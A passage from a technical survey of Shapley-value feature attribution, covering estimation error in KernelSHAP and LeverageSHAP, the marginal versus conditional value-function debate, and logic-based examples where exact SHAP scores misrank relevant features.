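where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In about one explanation in four, the less important feature comes out ahead. Getting this down to 5% takes about 540 contributions per feature. With 10,000, the standard error of the difference is 0.0028 and the order is almost never wrong.

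More features make it worse. If a third feature also has a true value of 0.08, then with 100 contributions each the most important feature fails to come first about 37% of the time. A bar chart of these scores would still look reasonable, since each bar is typically within 0.02 or so of its true height. (In practice the same orders often serve all the features, which correlates the errors and can raise or lower these percentages.)

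Averaging the scores from a random order and its reverse reduces the error. In the home-and-guarantor model, a single order credits the home with either 2 or 3 points, but an order and its reverse give one of each, which average to the exact score of 2.5. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that one such pair always gives exact scores if features interact only in pairs. With a three-way interaction, the scores may not be exact. For the model $f = abc$, with all three features present and a baseline of zeros, each feature's exact score is 1/3. The order $a, b, c$ gives all the credit to $c$, and its reverse gives it all to $a$, so the averaged scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

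### KernelSHAP and the choice of coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with the SHAP software, turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for scores that, added up over the features in a coalition, come as close as possible to that coalition's value:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

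under the condition that all the scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With these particular weights, and with every coalition in the sum, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The home-and-guarantor model is small enough to check by hand. Only two coalitions enter the sum, the home alone with a value of 2 and the guarantor alone with a value of 1, and both have weight $\tfrac12$. The scores must sum to 4, so the best fit adds 0.5 to each value, which again gives 2.5 and 1.5.

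For larger models, KernelSHAP solves the same regression on a random sample of coalitions. Each sampled coalition helps determine all the scores, whereas averaging differences requires the values with and without each feature. The software draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$, which favours very small and very large ones. With 10 features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

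The SHAP software adds two refinements. The first is paired sampling, which means that whenever the software draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement. With six features, for example, it evaluates $\{3, 4, 5, 6\}$ along with $\{1, 2\}$. The second is to include all coalitions of a given size when the budget allows, which avoids duplicates. Jullum and colleagues describe a further correction in their own package. Two coalitions of the same size should have the same weight, but by chance one may be drawn three times and the other once. Replacing these counts with expected weights, together with paired sampling, matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

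Sampling in proportion to $w(S)$ was a heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead samples coalitions by leverage score, a measure from regression theory of how strongly a data point can influence the fit. Sampling by leverage gives reliable regressions from few points. Computing the scores for $2^n$ coalitions would normally be impractical, but Musco and Witter proved that the leverage of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. The coalitions of each size therefore have a total leverage of 1, so their method, LeverageSHAP, picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions of size 1 or 99, compared with 2% of LeverageSHAP's.

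LeverageSHAP also comes with a guarantee. With a number of evaluations of the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta},$$

its estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

$\gamma$ measures the part of $v$ that no sum of separate scores can reproduce, relative to the part that such a sum can. If the features do not interact, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimate is exact. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large, and Musco and Witter found that accuracy gets worse as it grows. An analyst does not know $\gamma$ in advance, so they can use the guarantee to see how the number of evaluations needed grows with $n$, but not to calculate that number for a given model. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and restates the guarantee with the number of terms in place of $n$.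 With 100 features, including every single feature and every pair gives 5,050 terms.

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP. The sample size it proves sufficient has two parts. The first keeps the sampled regression stable, and grows like $n(\log n)^2$ for KernelSHAP and $n\log n$ for LeverageSHAP. The second grows with the inverse square of the error that the user will accept, and depends on the interactions in the model. KernelSHAP's bound is larger than LeverageSHAP's by a factor of about $\log n$ in the worst case, but for some models it is smaller by a factor of up to $n/\log n$.

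### Measured errors and error bars

Researchers need the true scores to measure an estimate's error, so they usually test estimators on tree models, whose exact Shapley values TreeSHAP can compute. Musco and Witter trained tree ensembles on eight data sets, computed the exact values this way, and gave each estimator $10n$ evaluations. The table shows the median error on four of the data sets, measured as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the vector of true scores.

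| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (house prices) | 13% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 20% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| NHANES (health survey) | 19% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Communities (crime rates) | 30% | 13% | 9.6% |

Most of the improvement over the plain version comes from the refinements. Paired sampling alone cut LeverageSHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more. An error of 13%, averaged over the whole list of features, means that the typical error per feature is about an eighth of the typical score. For features that score well below the typical level, even the sign is uncertain.

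Musco and Witter also found LeverageSHAP consistently more accurate than permutation sampling. Mayer and Wüthrich still prefer sampling each permutation together with its reverse, because this method recovers additive parts of a model exactly. A feature that interacts with no others contributes the same amount in every order, so one order is enough to score it. In KernelSHAP's regression, interactions among the other features can add error to that feature's score. Chen and colleagues looked for the best estimator in similar benchmarks with tree models and concluded that each has its merits in different settings. None of these tests covers large neural networks, whose true Shapley values nobody can compute for comparison.

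An analyst who doesn't know the true scores has to estimate the error. Mayer and Wüthrich derived a formula for the standard deviation of the errors in basic KernelSHAP. They also proved that with many samples the errors follow a normal distribution and shrink with the square root of the sample size. To check the formula, they ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations matched the observed ones well, even at the smallest sample size, 256.

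That number comes from a test on an artificial game with four features, which has only 14 coalitions apart from the empty and the full one. A sample of 256 includes each of these 18 times on average, and evaluating all 16 coalitions once would have given the exact answer. The test supports the formula, but it does not show that 256 samples are enough for a model with 100 features.

In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) derived how many samples are enough to make such a formula trustworthy on larger problems. They split the error of a whole family of estimators into a leading term, which is a variance divided by the number of samples, and a remainder. They proved that, for $n$ features, the remainder becomes negligible with samples of the order of $n(\log n)^4$ for KernelSHAP and $n(\log n)^2$ for LeverageSHAP.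 For 100 features, these expressions come to about 45,000 and 2,100, each multiplied by an unknown constant. These sizes are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough. Even when the formula is trustworthy, the error itself may be large.

The bootstrap is a more practical source of error bars. It resamples the coalitions already evaluated, recomputes the scores each time and measures how much they vary. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that an ordinary bootstrap still reports sampling error after every coalition has been evaluated, when the true sampling error is zero. Aanes developed a version that accounts for the limited number of coalitions. In two simulations on life-expectancy data, it did as well as or better than an existing method of that kind.

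Some software uses standard errors to decide when to stop sampling. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) updates the scores in small batches and stops when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 2.5%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. On bike-rental data this took 8.5 seconds, compared with 12.6 for KernelSHAP, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. This kind of rule is better at keeping the overall pattern of scores accurate than at keeping the features in the right order. If the scores range from $-0.3$ to 0.5, it allows a standard error of just under 0.02. At that level, the features worth 0.10 and 0.08 changed places 24% of the time. The standard error of the difference between two features' scores is a better guide to whether their order is reliable.

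### Errors that remain after every coalition

The error described so far comes from evaluating too few coalitions, and more computation can reduce it to zero. Two other errors can remain even when the software evaluates all $2^n$ coalitions.

Too little background data is one source of error. In the toy lender example, the income score is $2 \times (50 - \text{average income}) = 20$. If incomes in the population have a standard deviation of 15 and the software estimates their average from 10 randomly sampled background rows, the average has a standard error of 4.7 and the income score has a standard error of 9.5 points, nearly half the score. The score's standard error falls to 3 points with 100 rows and about 1 point with 1,000. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, because the model is linear and has only four. Rerunning the software with the same 10 rows gives exactly the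 same wrong score, and a bootstrap over coalitions gives an error estimate of zero.

More computation helps here only as long as the analyst has unused rows. For a fixed number of model runs, using more rows also means sampling fewer coalitions, because the number of runs is roughly the number of coalitions times the number of rows. Ten thousand runs allow 1,000 coalitions with 10 rows each or 100 coalitions with 100 rows each, and the second is better for a nearly additive model like this one.

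The other remaining error is a poorly estimated value function. It mainly affects conditional Shapley values, which require the model's average output among inputs that share the known feature values. Often hardly any such inputs exist. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the model $f = 10x_2$, which does not depend on $x_1$. The two features are independent and average zero, and the input to explain is $(5, 1)$, with an output of 10. In a data set of 100 rows, this input is the only one with $x_1 = 5$. An estimator that averages over matching rows therefore uses only this input, and it estimates that knowing $x_1 = 5$ raises the expected output from 0 to 10. Even though the calculation uses all four coalitions, it gives $x_1$ a score of 5, half of the credit, when the correct score is 0.

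More data would fix this particular error, since other rows with $x_1$ near 5 would show that it carries no information. Without more data, an analyst can average over similar rows or assume a form for the distribution, but both require assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, they add a second component of error that more data does not remove. Zhao and colleagues call the two components observation bias and structural bias, and show that reducing one tends to increase the other. More computation does little to reduce either. For example, Jullum and colleagues describe a common approach that fits a distribution to the data and draws random values for the missing features from it. More draws bring the result closer to the average under the fitted distribution, which may be far from the average under the real one.

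### LIME's random copies and the width of its neighbourhood

LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs, but no theorem fixes its weights. The user chooses the width of the neighbourhood, which determines how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls as it gets further from the original. A curved model can make that choice decisive. Take $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ at the input $x = 0.5$, and suppose that the weighted copies follow a normal distribution around the input with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-fitting straight line then has a slope of

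$$3(0.5^2 + \sigma^2) - 3.$$

The slope is $-2.22$ for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $+0.75$ for $\sigma = 1$, so the feature counts against the outcome in the narrow neighbourhood and in favour of it in the wide one. Both slopes correctly describe the model at their own scale.

The copies are also random, so the scores vary between runs. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 copies, the slope of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.25, so one run could easily give 0.5 and the next 1.0. Fixing the random seed makes the scores identical across runs but no more accurate. Using a hundred times as many copies would cut the standard error to 0.025, but it would not help the user choose a width.

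## How the treatment of missing features changes the answer

Even without sampling error, an attribution depends on how the software treats the features it counts as unknown. When only an applicant's income is known, for example, the software can draw the missing debt value from all applicants or only from those with the same income. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function, which defines this treatment, is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

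### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Write $x_S$ for the known values, $\bar S$ for the set of missing features and $X$ for a random input from the data. The marginal value function keeps the known features fixed and draws the missing ones without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function averages the model's output over inputs that share the known values:

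$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose the toy lender's background data consist of four applicants, with incomes and debts of (50, 20), (50, 10), (30, 5) and (30, 5). The averages are 40 and 10, as before, and our applicant is the first of the four. When only the income is known, the marginal calculation sets the income to 50 in all four rows and keeps their debts, which average 10, giving 570 points. The conditional calculation uses only the two rows that already have an income of 50. Their debts average 15, giving 555 points.

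| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 550 |
| Income | 570 | 555 |
| Debt | 520 | 540 |
| Both | 540 | 540 |

The marginal Shapley values are $+20$ for income and $-30$ for debt, the same as in the original comparison with the average applicant. The conditional values are $+2.5$ and $-12.5$. In these data, people with higher incomes also owe more, so learning that someone earns 50 also raises their expected debt, which cancels most of the benefit of the higher income.

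If the features are independent, the two versions agree. Applicants with an income of 50, for example, then have the same spread of debts as everyone else. In general, $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S})$, so both formulas average the same function over the same distribution. Each coalition's value, and therefore each feature's score, is the same under both formulas.

### Two features that are always equal

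The versions differ most clearly in an example from Janzing and colleagues. Two features are always equal, and each is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. They could be two columns that both record whether an applicant owns a home. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make the same prediction for every real applicant. For a homeowner, the output is 1 and the average output is $\tfrac12$, so the difference to divide between the two features is $\tfrac12$.

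In the marginal version, with the model $f = x_1$, knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output from $\tfrac12$ to 1, while knowing $x_2$ leaves it at $\tfrac12$ because the software still draws $x_1$ from the whole population. So $x_1$ gets a score of $\tfrac12$ and $x_2$ gets 0, and these scores swap if the model is $f = x_2$.

In the conditional version, knowing either column reveals the other, so $v$ is 1 for every coalition except the empty one. For both models,

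$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

Half of the credit therefore goes to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues point out that this doesn't violate Shapley's condition that a feature which changes nothing gets zero credit. The condition applies to $v$, not $f$, and learning $x_2$ does change $v$.

Exact duplicates are not necessary for this. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

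$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr).$$

If the model ignores $x_1$, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the score is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. With a correlation of 0.8 and both features equal to 1, the unused feature gets 40% of the credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when it was added to the features being scored, it received conditional credit and the other features' scores shrank.

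The marginal version has a different weakness, which the same example exposes. Let a model output 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$, and call its outputs on the two impossible inputs $w = f(1,0)$ and $u = f(0,1)$. The marginal scores for a homeowner are then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + w - u}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 + u - w}{4}.$$

No real applicant triggers $u$ or $w$, but their values determine how the two copies of the home-ownership column share the credit. With $w = 3$ and $u = 0$, the scores are $+1$ and $-\tfrac12$, so one copy counts for the applicant and the other against. The conditional scores are $\tfrac14$ each for any $u$ and $w$.

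*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind. The result covers models with two features that are always equal in the data and can take any value from 0 to 1. The models are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero on the data. If someone already knows the model's output for one input, that input's marginal Shapley values do not narrow down what the model does on any other real input. This is because every possible pattern of predictions on real inputs can be combined with off-distribution outputs that produce the same Shapley values.

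### Is dropping a feature an intervention?

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument about the computer program. Typing a new income into the file does not alter the debt in the next column. To ask what the program does when it has only the features in $S$ is to set those inputs by hand and leave the others as they were. With Pearl's notation for an intervention,

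$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. This is why many papers call the marginal version "interventional". The intervention cuts the link between known and missing features but keeps the links among the missing ones, so the software should draw the missing values together from a single row.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then used the marginal one as an approximation by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers treated this as a shortcoming and built better approximations to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop these corrections, which they considered unnecessary. In their view, the software had been computing the right quantity and only the theory was wrong.

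The experiments supporting this argument used linear models, with simulated data and readings from smartphone sensors. They compared marginal and conditional scores with each feature's coefficient times its difference from the average, and the marginal scores came much closer. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments show how far apart the two versions can be, but not which one is right.

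Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional score is unsound because it confuses correlation with causation. With two features, it equals the average of two causal scores, one that assumes $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one that assumes the reverse. This is a good objection to reading a conditional score causally. But the score can also be read as how much the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value, which implies nothing about causes.

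The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version anyway, gives the example of age and possession of a driving licence. Filling in one without regard to the other produces licensed drivers below the age of 16. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a data set in which someone has added the product of two features as a third, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. If the software fixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws $x_3$ from the data, almost every input it tries will violate the equation. The model has had no training examples like these, so its outputs there are a by-product of how it happens to extrapolate. (A dishonest developer can also exploit such inputs to hide what a model does.)

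Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better engineering can at least partly fix. The home-ownership example suggests otherwise, because its scores are exact and no amount of data about real applicants would reveal $u$ or $w$.

The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say the marginal version is more widely used. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that intervenes on the known features but excludes off-distribution inputs. It uses a classifier to detect them, so the scores may depend on how good the classifier is.

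### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist who trains a model to learn about a disease doesn't care about that particular model, since many others would fit equally well, so the explanation should be "true to the data".

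They tested the first case on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Then they set the top-ranked feature to its average, then the next, up to ten features, and tracked the predicted log odds of default (the weighted sum before its conversion to a probability). Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. Conditional values give some credit to features the model barely uses, and changing those has little effect.

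The test favors the marginal version almost by construction. The log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log odds change when that feature is set to its average. The experiment also measures how editing the applicant's file changes the prediction, not whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues used gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick only one feature from a correlated group. If the lasso picks the wrong gene, the marginal version gives the true gene no credit. The conditional version spreads credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

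Spreading the credit also gives some to genes that are merely correlated with a true one, so the ranking is better for choosing which genes to test next than for identifying causes. An elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, also spreads the credit, and with marginal values it did about as well as the conditional version. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

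Conditional credit for unused features could also help auditors. If a lender leaves sex out of its model but other features stand in for it, sex can still receive a conditional score. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

The choice of version can also affect how confident people are in the decisions they make using the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58% without changing accuracy, while marginal values had no clear effect on confidence. Part of this difference may come from how the scores were estimated. The study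 approximated them with a trained network, which identified the most important feature 80% of the time for the marginal version but only 63% for the conditional one.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22, and reject the idea that one can simply pick whichever suits the task. The marginal version requires the model's outputs on inputs that don't occur, and the conditional version requires a separate model of how the features depend on one another, for up to $2^n$ coalitions.

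The conditional version also depends on which columns someone chooses to list. Go back to the home-and-guarantor model, $2a + b + ab$, and suppose that homes and guarantors are independent and so rare that the average output is close to zero. The conditional scores for an applicant with both are then about 2.5 and 1.5. Now add a column that duplicates the guarantor column. The predictions stay the same, but the home's score becomes

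$$\phi_a = \tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac23 \cdot 3 \approx 2.67,$$

and each guarantor column gets 0.67. The home has gained, and the guarantor's total has fallen from 1.5 to 1.33. The reason is that in a random order of three columns, the home is now more likely to come after at least one guarantor column, where it also earns the interaction point. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature with a perfectly correlated, harmless-looking twin. Two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers because one listed the twin and the other did not. Marginal scores avoid this particular problem as long as the model ignores the extra column.

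Some objections to feature attribution have nothing to do with missing values. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero. The expected product is zero until every feature is known, so whichever feature is added last accounts for the whole output. Averaged over all orders, each feature gets an equal share. For $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other.

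A score can also mislead someone who wants to change the result. Suppose $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is 2 at $x = 1$ and 0 on average, so the feature's score at $x = 1$ is $+2$. The output peaks there, so raising $x$ would lower it, though a person might infer the opposite from the positive score. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, and recommend methods designed for specific uses. Their examples support the narrower claim that a person can't tell from a Shapley value which change to make.

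### A simulation with correlated features

In 2026 Cickovic and Serafino published a simulation of how much ordinary correlations between features matter in practice. It appeared in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog where Bank of England staff, including these two, give their own views. They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one data set and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

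Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each data set. They ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which trace the average prediction as a single feature varies) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy the model loses when a feature is shuffled). They then compared each ranking with the order of the weights that had generated the outcome, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

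The rank correlation was close to 1 when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and some runs had a negative correlation. Features with little or no weight sometimes replaced features among the three strongest true drivers in the top ten.

These figures measure how well the attributions agree with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted model. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is nearly identical and a random forest happens to split mostly on $x_2$. An attribution that ranks $x_2$ first describes the forest correctly but counts as an error in the simulation. A low score can therefore come from the explanation, the model or both, and the design does not separate them. Comparing the attribution rankings for the linear regression with its fitted coefficients would have helped.

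So the simulation is evidence against a common use of SHAP, which is to fit a model, rank the features and treat the top ones as the drivers of the outcome. It gives no reason to think that SHAP misreports what a model does. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features, for instance into credit behaviour and demographics, and reporting a score for each group. They add that few machine-learning projects have the structure to do this, and that defining the groups can become a research task.

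### When a low score justifies dropping a feature

Scientists often use SHAP to decide which features to discard. They average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the data set and drop the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that dropping features this way is unsafe with marginal SHAP values, even if a feature's score is exactly zero for every real input.

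In the home-ownership example, if $w = 1$ and $u = 2$, the formula gives $\phi_1 = 0$ for everyone. Yet the model uses $x_1$, since $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,0) = 1$. Dropping $x_1$ would do no harm here because $x_2$ duplicates it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a case where dropping a feature would do harm. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, and the model's output on the ring depends on both coordinates. They used a linear program to choose outputs off the ring that make the first coordinate's score zero everywhere on the ring. Anyone who averaged the scores over real data would get zero and discard a feature that the predictions need.

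Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by examining more of the impossible inputs. They include every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not the combination occurs. They proved that a feature's marginal score is zero on all of these inputs if and only if the model's output on them never depends on that feature. In practice, an analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks every link between features, and then computes and averages the SHAP values on the shuffled table.

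Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so they also proved a version for small ones. Suppose that the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, that there are $d$ features, and that a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that does not use the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2\epsilon.$$

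A similar bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for the scores that KernelSHAP computes, even if they aren't close to the true Shapley values.

Because of the factor $d^2$, the guarantee is useful only when the average score is very small. With 10 features, an average score of 0.0001 guarantees a typical error below 0.1. With 50 features, an average score of 0.001 gives a bound of 2.5 on the squared error, which is uninformative because the squared difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1.

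The bound also applies to the shuffled inputs, not the real ones. If only 1% of the shuffled inputs fall where real data lie, $g$ can have an average squared error of 0.01 and still be completely wrong on every real input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better feature-selection methods exist, and they offer the shuffle to people who already use SHAP to select features.

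## Why exact attributions can still mislead

Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact and the features are independent. Evaluating every coalition removes sampling error, and independence makes the marginal and conditional versions agree, so there is no dispute about how to handle missing features. The scores can still mislead because people use them to judge things the formula doesn't measure, such as whether a feature determined the prediction or what would happen if the feature changed.

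### A decisive feature that scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, work through a decision tree with two yes-or-no features. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is $-\tfrac12$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $\tfrac32$ when $x_2 = 1$. All four inputs are equally likely, and the one to explain is $(1, 1)$. The value of a coalition is the average output over the inputs that match its known features:

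| Known features | Matching outputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac54\bigr) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

Completeness holds, since the scores sum to $\tfrac14$ and the output is $\tfrac14$ above average. But anyone who reads these scores as importance would conclude that $x_2$ matters and $x_1$ doesn't, when the reverse is true. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, so changing $x_2$ alone has no effect. The score for $x_1$ is zero because learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by $\tfrac14$ if $x_2$ is still unknown and lowers it by $\tfrac14$ if $x_2$ is already known, and these two changes cancel.

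The misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) replaces the outputs $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, which gives scores of 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$. Comparing the input with a single baseline doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, the model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. Against a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores at $(1, 1)$ are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

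These examples come from researchers who explain predictions with logic instead of scores. Their basic concept is the abductive explanation. For an input $v$, it is a set $X$ of features that guarantees the prediction, meaning that for every possible input $x$,

$$x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x) = f(v),$$

and that contains no smaller set with the same property. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. If a lender approves anyone who has a home or a guarantor, an applicant with both has two abductive explanations, the home alone and the guarantor alone, so both features are relevant. In the tree, the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, so the relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

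### How common the mismatch is

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions from four yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 possible inputs. The table gives the share of functions with a mismatch on at least one input. It compares scores by size, ignoring their sign.

| Mismatch | Share of functions |
|---|---|
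| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because a Shapley value averages over coalitions in which the decisive features are still unknown. A feature that matters for some other input will therefore usually get some credit for this one too. The percentages also count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs produces a mismatch. The same study's raw counts imply much lower rates per prediction: at most 10% for the second mismatch, at most about 4% for the third and 0.16% for the fourth. Trained models also aren't Boolean functions drawn at random, so their rates may differ.

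*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example of the rare fourth case. Its function can be thought of as an alarm that sounds if the system is switched on and exactly two of three sensors fire. In the input to explain, the system is on and all three sensors fire, so the alarm stays silent. The sensor readings alone guarantee this, so the switch is irrelevant, yet it has the highest score. If 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the sensors are known to have fired, the chance that exactly two fire is $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ or 0. Learning that the system is on doubles the chance of an alarm, which adds $\tfrac{3}{16}$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ or 0. The switch's score is the average of these increases, 0.17, while each sensor gets $-0.12$.

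The paper also proves that these mismatches occur in functions of arbitrarily many variables. To give a relevant feature a score of zero, for instance, it uses that feature to choose between two copies of the same rule. Suppose a lender checks the applicant's credit record for a single application and the partner's record for a joint one. A couple with two good records applies jointly and is approved. The type of application is relevant because "joint application" and "partner has a good record" together guarantee approval. But learning that the application is joint raises the expected output if only the partner's record is known and lowers it by the same amount if only the applicant's is known, so the score is exactly zero. Replacing each record with a rule that combines many features extends the example to arbitrarily many features.

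*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* extends the result to models with continuous inputs and outputs. These include Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. All of these results are existence proofs, so they don't show how often trained models behave this way.

### Corrected SHAP scores and their cost

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. Theirs has only two values:

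$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the tree, the coalitions $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ have a value of 1 and the other two have a value of 0. The corrected scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for categories with no numerical order, such as breeds of dog.

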